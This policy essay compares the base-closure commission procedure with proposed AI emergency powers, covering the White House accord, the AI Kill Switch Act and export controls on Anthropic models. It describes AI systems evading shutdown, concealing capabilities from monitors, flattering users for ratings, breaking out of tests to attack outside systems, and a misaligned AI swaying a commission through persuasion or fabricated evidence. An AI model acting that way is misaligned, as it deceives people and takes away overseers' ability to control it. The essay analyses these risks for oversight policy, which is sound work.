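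The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of these top questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. If eight weeks of discussion and the best available evidence do so little to reduce the disagreement, a few months of public hearings are unlikely to do much more.

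A commission could make more progress on whether shutdown works, because it could order drills. Each developer would have to stop every running copy of a model, and the commission would record how long it took, which customers lost service, and whether any copy kept running. The results would be comparable across companies, much as the 1988 commission's ratings were comparable across bases. A drill might not predict how a more capable model would behave, especially one that recognized the drill. But it could answer Paul's question about doctors fairly directly, by showing which medical services depend on the model.

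The disagreement about timing matters less if a measure takes effect only after a specified event. Suppose a halt to training would cost the country 100 units, and Congress agrees to impose one if independent evaluators find that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown. A skeptic who sees a 1 percent chance of that finding expects the rule to cost 1 unit. A senator who sees a 50 percent chance expects it to cost 50 units but also to prevent a disaster worse than that. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing on a forecast. Members of Congress backed base closure without knowing whose bases would close, whereas senators could back this rule because each is confident in a different forecast.

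This would also have given Kennedy and Paul some of what each wanted. Paul's committee would have studied the problem, but nothing would have followed from its report unless Congress acted again. If a commission's findings took effect by default, Paul would get the study and Kennedy would get a deadline for it to lead to action. The weakness is that the skeptic has to trust the trigger. If the evaluators can be fooled into a false finding, a rule that seemed to carry a loss of 1 unit could easily carry a loss of 100.

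### Contesting the facts on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that people disagree honestly, but some will not. The all-or-nothing rule stops legislators from trading one item on a list for another, but the base-closure procedure did not stop anyone from disputing the facts behind the list. Southern California's campaigners in 1995 had every right to argue that the Pentagon had misjudged their shipyard. A frontier developer could dispute a commission's evidence in the same way, and so could a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could do this without appearing before the commission, by persuading employees, journalists or voters, who might then repeat its arguments sincerely.

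AI systems are already fairly persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the statement with one of 19 AI models that was trying to change their minds. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

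In the most persuasive setup, the models moved opinion by an average of about 16 points, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with two of the models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Further training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27 percent.

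Models were most persuasive when instructed to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30 percent of the factual claims were inaccurate. Even if the claims persuaded nobody, a commission's staff would have trouble dealing with them, because an AI system can produce claims much faster than people can check them.

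The experiment probably overstates how easily someone could sway a commission. The participants were paid to have the conversation and heard only one side, often about issues they had not thought about much. Commissioners would know the subject and hear from opponents, but they would also face a much longer campaign, possibly using models more persuasive than those of 2025. Under Paul's rule that Congress should understand the technology before acting, someone who wanted to protect a model would only need to keep the experts arguing, not convince the commissioners that the model was safe.

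Silent approval offers some protection against this tactic, because doubt alone no longer helps opponents once a commission's order takes effect by default. They would do better to focus on the earlier stages, when the evaluators report their findings and the commission votes. On a commission of eight, like the one in the 1990 act, four members could deny the others a majority, so in that respect a commission is an easier target than the Senate. But eight people are also easier to protect, and the law could require them to disclose everyone who contacts them about a case. It could also require a second team to repeat any analysis that relied on an AI model, using a model from a different developer.

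The all-or-nothing rule could make false claims more damaging. If a commission proposed restrictions on five models and the evidence against one proved to be wrong, Congress could not remove that model and keep the rest. It would have to accept the mistaken restriction or reject the four justified ones. Someone who wanted to block all five restrictions would need to discredit only the weakest case. A commission might therefore do better to issue a separate order for each model, at least when the evidence for each is independent.

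A company could also exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, or an AI system could fabricate evidence against a competing system. The possibility of manipulation does not discredit the skeptics either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption should be judged on its evidence, whoever else might find it useful. A commission could limit the damage from false claims on both sides by ordering a short suspension while it checks a disputed finding. If the suspension expired automatically unless the commission confirmed the finding, a false alarm would halt a model for only a few days or weeks, and opponents could not keep a dangerous model running just by prolonging the argument.

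## The White House accord and the companies that would bear the cost

An AI company could lose customers if it were suspended for even a few days. In base closure, the losses fell on particular towns, and Congress agreed to the procedure before anyone knew which ones. An AI emergency law would fall mainly on a handful of companies, which already know they would be affected. They therefore have reason to fight it, though in September 2026 the heads of several of these companies called for the industry to slow down.

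### The calls to slow down

The idea was circulating inside the companies before their leaders endorsed it. On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no company could responsibly keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, though he expected progress to seem fast even then. The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed.

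The AI company leaders agreed on less than the headlines suggested. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman said pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, governments to help those companies coordinate, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's direction. He had already proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

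Two leaders disagreed outright. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should make sure its own models are safe, and that the threat of liability already gave companies a reason to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

Stanciuc reported that Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation. A less flattering explanation for Anthropic's request is that a company in the lead has something to gain if everyone slows down, because its rivals will find it harder to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But that does not explain why Altman agreed, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI. Karpf allows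 that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but his main argument is that the public should not have to depend on it.

### What the six companies signed

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies all made the same four promises. The accord gave no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3, after officials met the companies. The table combines Mascellino's account of the promises with the dates from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

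| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
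| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire one by December 31; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House calling these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, an auditor could find that a company met its own standards without finding that its models were safe.

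The accord doesn't let anyone outside a company stop a model. The auditor can report a failed control, and the board committee can insist that managers fix it, but the committee is part of the company. The government gains no new power to order a shutdown, although it keeps older ones, such as the export-control powers it used against Anthropic in June.

The promises are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord leaves unclear what happens to a company that breaks them. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump had taken the same voluntary approach in June, when he signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs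 AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) explains that the order encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

Voluntary oversight has some value. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective if the government and other interested groups take part. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing outside evaluators to bank examiners. He argues that examiners influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. Auditors under the accord don't have the threat of such penalties behind them.

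### A task force that advises

Five days after the signing, Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The base-closure commissioners, by contrast, were outsiders whom the Senate confirmed under the 1990 act.

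The charter gives the task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also covers preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The members adopted the charter on October 15, Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the report is due in mid-February 2027. They also asked the president's science advisers to evaluate AI risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability".

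The leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate repairs. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief will build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and other problems. A commission on AI emergencies would need such a system, since companies often learn of an incident first. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) describes the Cabinet as "fiercely divided" over AI, so even the officials who would have to enforce an emergency measure may not agree on one.

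### Who would pay for a shutdown or a halt

The cost of an AI emergency measure depends heavily on what it stops. The table shows who would probably lose from each of the four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Who loses most | What happens to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down one model | Its developer and that company's investors | They have to switch to another model |
| Holding back a release | The developer | They keep the models they have |
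| Halting large training runs | All frontier developers, chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders | They keep the models they have but miss improvements |
| Suspending data centers | All of the above, and towns with data centers | They lose every service that runs there |

When the government shuts down one model, much of the business its developer loses goes to rivals, because customers need a replacement. Business users have to move their software and test it again, which may be expensive if they have built a lot around the old model. A training halt spares those users but hurts suppliers more. Developers would buy fewer chips and rent less computing power, and a new data center might earn too little to repay the loans that funded it.

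A training halt could cost investors a great deal of money. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The companies hope for these valuations, but investors may not accept them. If both companies reached them and a training halt then reduced each by a tenth, shareholders would lose $340 billion, about 50 times the $6.6 billion a year that GAO expected all four early rounds of base closures to save.

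Such stakes would justify enormous political spending. Lobbying that lowered the chance of that halt by one percentage point would be worth $3.4 billion to the shareholders. By comparison, Southern California's campaigners spent close to $1 million in 1995 to protect their bases.

A halt now would mostly hurt employees, founders and large investors, but once these companies sell shares to the public, it would also hurt people in every congressional district whose retirement savings are in funds that own the shares. Congress would therefore find it easier to pass an emergency law before the offerings. Later shareholders would have had some notice, though, because Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

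Towns with data centers most resemble towns with bases. A town that has planned its budget around a data center's taxes will want its representative to protect that revenue. Suspending every data center would harm all of these towns, giving their representatives good reason to work together. If a commission chose a few sites from a longer list, most towns would escape, as most base towns did. But an emergency order has to cover every site running the dangerous model, so the commission could not spare one simply because another was cheaper to close.

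### How the companies differ from base towns

Towns with military bases were politically strong, as AI companies are, but they could not find enough allies once the closure list was published. The comparison therefore depends on whether AI companies could find more.

Like the hospitals facing the Medicare payment board, frontier developers have reason to oppose the law before a commission exists. A representative with a military base in the district could support the base-closure procedure and hope the base would stay open, but a general training halt would be certain to stop every frontier developer's work.

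The companies may not have allies everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so relatively few members of Congress represent large numbers of their employees. Customers live in every district, but a training halt would leave them with the AI they already use, and few people write to Congress about a product that does not exist yet. A shutdown of several popular models, by contrast, would deprive businesses across the country of something they relied on, and the developers could ask them to complain.

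The companies also hold much of the evidence, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, whereas base towns did not control the records the commission relied on. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor.

The largest difference may be that a halt could spread losses through the economy. Even closing a base as large as Kelly could not plausibly have caused a national recession. If a long training halt pushed down share prices and left lenders with bad loans, districts with no AI employees would suffer too. A company could cite that risk to oppose any halt, even a short one that would do little damage. A commission would need its own economists to judge whether a particular halt would cause such widespread losses.

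Suppose, in the same units as the earlier voting example, that a training halt brings each of the 435 House districts 20 units of benefit by making a disaster less likely, and costs the AI companies 2,000 units in total. To win a majority against the halt, the companies need 218 representatives, each of whom will want favors worth more than the 20 units their district would give up. Those favors would total more than 4,360 units, so the companies are better off accepting the halt.

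If members doubt the danger and value the halt at only 5 units per district, the price of a majority falls to about 1,090 units, which the companies can afford. They could also win the 290 votes needed to override a veto for about 1,450. The hosts of closing bases were in a weaker position, because a majority would have cost them more than twice what they stood to lose. A small group of losers is therefore easy to outvote only while its total loss is small compared with what everyone else thinks they are gaining. That gain is easier to doubt with a halt than with a base closure, because the savings from a closed base appeared in the budget, while nobody can observe a disaster that a halt prevented.

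### Why a company might want a binding rule

A good argument on the other side is that a measure that puts the cost on a few rich companies and makes everyone else safer looks much like base closure. The companies may also want the measure, if each is willing to slow down but fears losing ground to the others. Amodei describes a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, which is a collective dilemma like the one Congress faced before 1988.

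Suppose two developers each choose between racing and slowing down. The table shows one developer's result, which includes both its profit and the value it puts on a lower risk of catastrophe. The numbers are again invented.

| | If the rival races | If the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 10 | 16 |
| The company slows down | 4 | 12 |

Each company gets more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 10 each, although they would get 12 each if both slowed down. A law that binds both solves the problem without requiring either to trust the other. It could also protect them from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to agree among themselves to hold back their products.

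This works only for companies that worry about the danger. If the 12 consists of 8 units of profit and 4 of reduced risk, a company that considers its own models safe, and is not worried about anyone else's, counts only the 8 and would rather race for 10. Zuckerberg's position is close to that. Huang has even less to gain, because a chip maker loses sales when its customers slow down, whichever of them is ahead.

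A rule that shuts down a single model is easier for developers to support in advance than one that halts all training. Suppose one of five developers, each equally likely, will have its model shut down and lose 100 units, while the other four split its customers equally and gain 25 each. Before anyone knows whose model it will be, each developer's expected result is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 25 = 0, so any benefit from a safer industry makes the rule worth supporting. The developers are behind a veil of ignorance, but a thinner one than in base closure, because some are more likely than others to have an accident. Mascellino notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. A developer with a poor record would expect to lose from the rule, and one with a good record might support it partly to hurt its rivals.

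According to Huamani, Musk told *The Economist* that competitors could review a new model for a week or two, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep one another honest. Competitors also have an incentive to exaggerate, so a commission could use their reviews to find problems but should have its own staff confirm them.

### What the companies did after September

Any leading developer that wanted a binding rule could have pressed for one at the White House, but all six companies signed an accord that created none. None of its four promises limits how fast a company may improve its models, although pacing was why Amodei wrote his essay. Zuckerberg and Huang could sign without giving up their objections to new regulation.

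The accord is weaker evidence against the companies than it seems, because the administration did not want regulation either and nobody offered the companies a binding rule to accept or reject. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei may have signed the strongest agreement he could get. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

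The steps the companies took at their own expense are more informative. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have cost OpenAI something, though it was still seeking private money and announced more autonomous AI products on the day of the accord. Anthropic did not delay its offering, which Karpf takes as a sign of how far its concern went. Both companies later gave evaluators access, and Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. These steps cost far less than a halt, and the companies could reverse them.

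The companies' conduct suggests that some of them will accept inspection, and perhaps common rules, if their rivals must too. But it gives little reason to think they would accept an outsider's order to stop training. OpenAI came closest when it endorsed international work on when development should slow or stop, but it did not propose a body that could give the order.

Even a sincere supporter of a procedure may turn against it when an order affects them, as Senator Specter did over Philadelphia's shipyard. An AI emergency order would have to be as hard to undo as a base-closure list, because a developer that had asked for the rule might resist it once it applied to its own model. The developers' support would therefore be most useful now, while several are asking for common rules and none faces an order under them.

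## The AI Kill Switch Act and trust in the executive

Developers and legislators would more readily accept an order they could not undo if they trusted the official who issued it. Congress did not trust the executive to choose bases alone, so it created a commission. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, by Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would create no such commission. It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a model. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, so the bill would work as intended only if the administration treated companies evenly and agreed with Congress that some models need stopping.

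### Which models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others, for example through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

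It is unclear whether a company would count the revenue from each model separately. If it did, a model released this year would have earned nothing last year, so the law would not cover it until at least next January, even though people understand new models least.

The secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. The definitions need some flexibility because $100 million buys more computing power as prices fall. But an administration could also use the updates to bring a company under the law or exempt it. In base closure, Congress had a chance to reject the selection criteria before the Pentagon applied them.

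### What would count as an incident

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
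- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last category is very broad because it requires no harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but the category is not limited to them. A customer-service agent that flatters people to get better ratings has arguably also pursued an unintended goal. On that reading, most large models have probably had an incident already, and the secretary could choose which incidents to act on.

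The definition may also be too narrow, since it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an exact repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not trigger the power. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking a test when they attacked.

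### From throttling to full shutdown

Each company would have to keep the technical means to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the model down completely. The secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

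The secretary could choose any of these steps and could start with a full shutdown, but the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither could block the order.

The company would then have to comply, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The duty to preserve weights would have helped METR, which never got to test the main model in the July attack. The department would verify compliance by audit or inspection, and the secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony. But the bill exempts the companies' non-public information from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders would have trouble judging whether an order was justified.

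The reporting deadline is long for an emergency law. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while California allows 24 hours for the most urgent ones. The company may also take a while to notice the incident. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the system missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all 10 trials.

### Appeals and fines

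The company would have 48 hours after an order to petition the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. The secretary could therefore uphold their own order by doing nothing, whereas in base closure Congress's inaction let stand a list that someone else had drawn up.

The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill does not prevent the court from suspending the order while it considers the case, but it also does not require the court to rule quickly. The order would have no expiry date, and the secretary would not have to review it periodically.

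Violators would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that earned just $500 million a year from its models would lose about 15 days' revenue for each day of defiance. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned much more than that could pay the fine and keep the model running. The secretary's stronger option against such a company is to ask the attorney general to sue, because ignoring a court order is much riskier than paying a fine.

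### How the bill differs from base closure

| | Base closure (1990 act) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Pentagon proposes, a commission revises and the president approves | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two officials |
| What they decide on | One list of many bases | One company's technology, after an incident |
| What Congress can do | Reject the whole list before it takes effect | Read a report after the order |
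| Time before the decision takes effect | Four and a half months or more | As soon as the company can comply |
| Who hears objections | The commission, at public hearings | The secretary, then an appeals court |

The bill's main advantage is speed. An official who learns that a model is attacking a hospital network cannot wait for hearings, and a commission of eight might take days to meet. An order against one company also gives legislators nothing to trade, so Congress does not need an all-or-nothing rule to protect the order from bargaining.

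But the all-or-nothing rule also restrained the president, who could not spare a friend's base without rejecting the entire list. Under the AI bill, the homeland security secretary could act against one company and leave its rival alone. The base-closure commission could also correct omissions by adding bases that the Pentagon had left out, as it did with Kelly and McClellan. The AI bill would let a company appeal an order, but nobody could appeal the secretary's failure to issue one.

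The courts would have to do some of the commission's work, although they did very little of it in base closure. When Senator Specter challenged the closure of the Philadelphia shipyard, the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts could not review the president's approval of the list of bases to close. The AI bill offers companies more protection, but a judge would see the evidence only after the model had stopped running.

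### The British proposal

British members of Parliament had proposed a broader power two months earlier, in May 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centers as well as AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Several other MPs supported it, as did the founder of the advocacy group ControlAI, who argued that Britain would never be truly sovereign over AI if it could not stop a model that threatened its national security.

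In Britain, a company would normally challenge a minister's order by judicial review in the High Court. The judge would ask whether the minister had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision, and could suspend the order until the case was decided. British judges cannot strike down the act of Parliament that grants the power, whereas an American court could find such a power unconstitutional.

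British ministers usually have a majority in the House of Commons, so MPs who vote for an emergency power can expect their own side to use it first. Lieu, by contrast, is proposing to give one to an administration that his party opposes.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The Trump administration has already restricted AI models without the bill. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in practice closed them to everyone. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

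The government had good reason to worry about a model that would help people break into computers. But a restriction on foreign nationals was a poor fit for the problem, since an American criminal could use the same method. The department also had no settled rules for when to restore access.

Lieu cited the June order as a reason for his bill, but the bill might not have applied in that case. Bypassing a model's safeguards is not clearly one of the four kinds of incident the bill covers, especially when researchers do it to test the model. The bill would also leave export-control law in place. An administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls, which do not guarantee companies an answer within five days.

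It is hard to tell from the June controls alone whether the government singled out Anthropic. They lasted only 18 days, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also mentions White House restrictions on OpenAI's models. The restrictions worried other countries, whose businesses and governments depend on American models. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

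### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon has given companies more reason for suspicion. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. The designation suggests how an administration might treat a developer that disagrees with it, though it is not an AI emergency measure, since it did not stop the public from using Claude.

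Two courts have reached different results in the dispute. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

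The government argues with some force that an army cannot safely rely on a model that the supplier might alter or withdraw during a war. But the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep much the same ability. A company would need to be able to stop its model at any moment to satisfy the Department of Homeland Security, and the Pentagon could then refuse to buy from it because of that ability. Congress would have to settle this conflict before passing the bill, perhaps by forbidding agencies to penalize a company for a shutdown mechanism that the law requires.

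### Would companies and legislators trust the secretary?

The fear that an administration would choose its targets politically is much like the fear that Weinberger's 1986 proposals and Cheney's 1990 list provoked in Congress. But members could block those closures, while an AI company would have to obey the secretary's order before contesting it.

In the earlier example of five developers, the one whose model is shut down loses 100 units and the other four gain 25 each, so with an impartial secretary each expects zero. Suppose one developer has quarreled with the administration and has a 60 percent chance of a shutdown, while each of the others has a 10 percent chance. The disfavored developer expects 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 25 = −50, and each of the others expects 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 25 = 12.5, so four of the five developers would gain from a biased secretary.

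Districts that expected unfair treatment in base closures had representatives who could vote against the procedure. A disfavored AI company has no vote in Congress, and its competitors may quietly support the secretary's power. Fear of selective use would therefore probably be less of an obstacle to passing the AI bill than it was to passing Armey's in 1987. That fear could still undermine the law once it was in force, because the secretary would depend on companies to report their incidents. A developer that expected unfair treatment would have a strong incentive to interpret "incident" as narrowly as it legally could.

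Some conservatives distrust the power as well. Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative website Townhall, that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the secretary would have to identify an incident, keep the response proportionate and defend it in court. But the broad definition of loss of control gives the warning some basis, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

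Congress could reduce the suspicion without slowing the secretary down much. It could define loss of control to include only cases that cause or threaten serious harm, and require the secretary to explain in writing, soon after issuing an order, why other models with the same defect were not subject to one. A president could still favor a friendly company, but a court or a congressional committee could examine the explanation.

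### Whether the administration wants to act

The Pentagon wanted to close bases, so Congress only had to worry about which ones it would choose. With AI, Congress would also have to worry that an administration might do nothing. Under the bill, the secretary "may" order a shutdown, and a president who saw no danger could prevent one. The base-closure procedure would not solve this problem by itself, because a round ended if the president refused to approve a list.

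President Trump's position has varied. In April 2026, an interviewer asked whether the government should have safeguards on AI, such as a "kill switch", and he answered, "There should be," according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). By September he was more dismissive. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". He also did not want to lose ground to China. The next day he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*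 (2026) reported that he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

These remarks would be consistent if Trump likes a kill switch that he controls but dislikes rules that would bind him or slow the companies down. In June, his administration restricted Anthropic's models without asking Congress for new powers, which fits that reading.

### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18, making him their fourth-ranking leader. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported late that month that his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new members arrive. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

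The bill has some support in both parties. Moran is a Republican, and so is Senator Kennedy, who wrote the AI Emergency Button Act. Two other House members, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. Giella explains that it would direct the government's standards institute to develop ways to track AI agents and revoke their access. Some of Trump's supporters want to go further. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported in May on a letter calling for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before deployment.

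However, not everyone who wants stronger oversight wants this bill. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, and the letter's signatories want the government to act before a model's release. Lieu's bill also competes with the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject a law that prevented states from going beyond federal standards. Trahan moved toward his position in a summary released on November 19, which would preserve state laws that offer more protection, but she had not yet published matching bill text.

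Even a bill that satisfied both sides would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Before the election, Trump said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress. He predicted that Democrats would make a deal after a month or two of vetoes (Tom Sanders, 2026, *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*), so the threat sounds more like a bargaining position than a permanent refusal. But White House officials were studying what Trump could do without Congress. Since he can already restrict models through export controls, he needs the bill less than its sponsors do.

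Trump would probably accept Lieu's bill more readily than an independent commission, because his own appointee would control the switch. Democrats might object for the same reason. One compromise would be to delay the power until the next president takes office in January 2029, although an emergency could easily come sooner. Neither party knows who that president will be, so both would be voting behind something like the veil of ignorance that helped base closure.

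Congress could instead grant the power now and let it expire after two years unless both chambers renewed it. Democrats could then end it by withholding their votes. Without an expiry date, they would have to pass a repeal, which the president could veto, and 34 senators could sustain the veto.

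## Which AI emergency decisions meet the conditions

Congress might want to insulate several decisions, such as whether to shut down one model, whether to declare an emergency, whether to halt all training above a certain size, and how to share out a cut it has already voted for. The table rates these four decisions against the five conditions under which the procedure worked for military bases.

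| Condition | Declaring an emergency | Shutting down one model | Halting all training above a size | Sharing out an agreed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | No | Partly, after visible harm | No | Yes |
| Local losses that nobody can place yet | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Narrow task, comparable units | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Trusted experts, checked data | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
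| Executive does not steer | No | No | Partly | Yes, if the commission writes the list |

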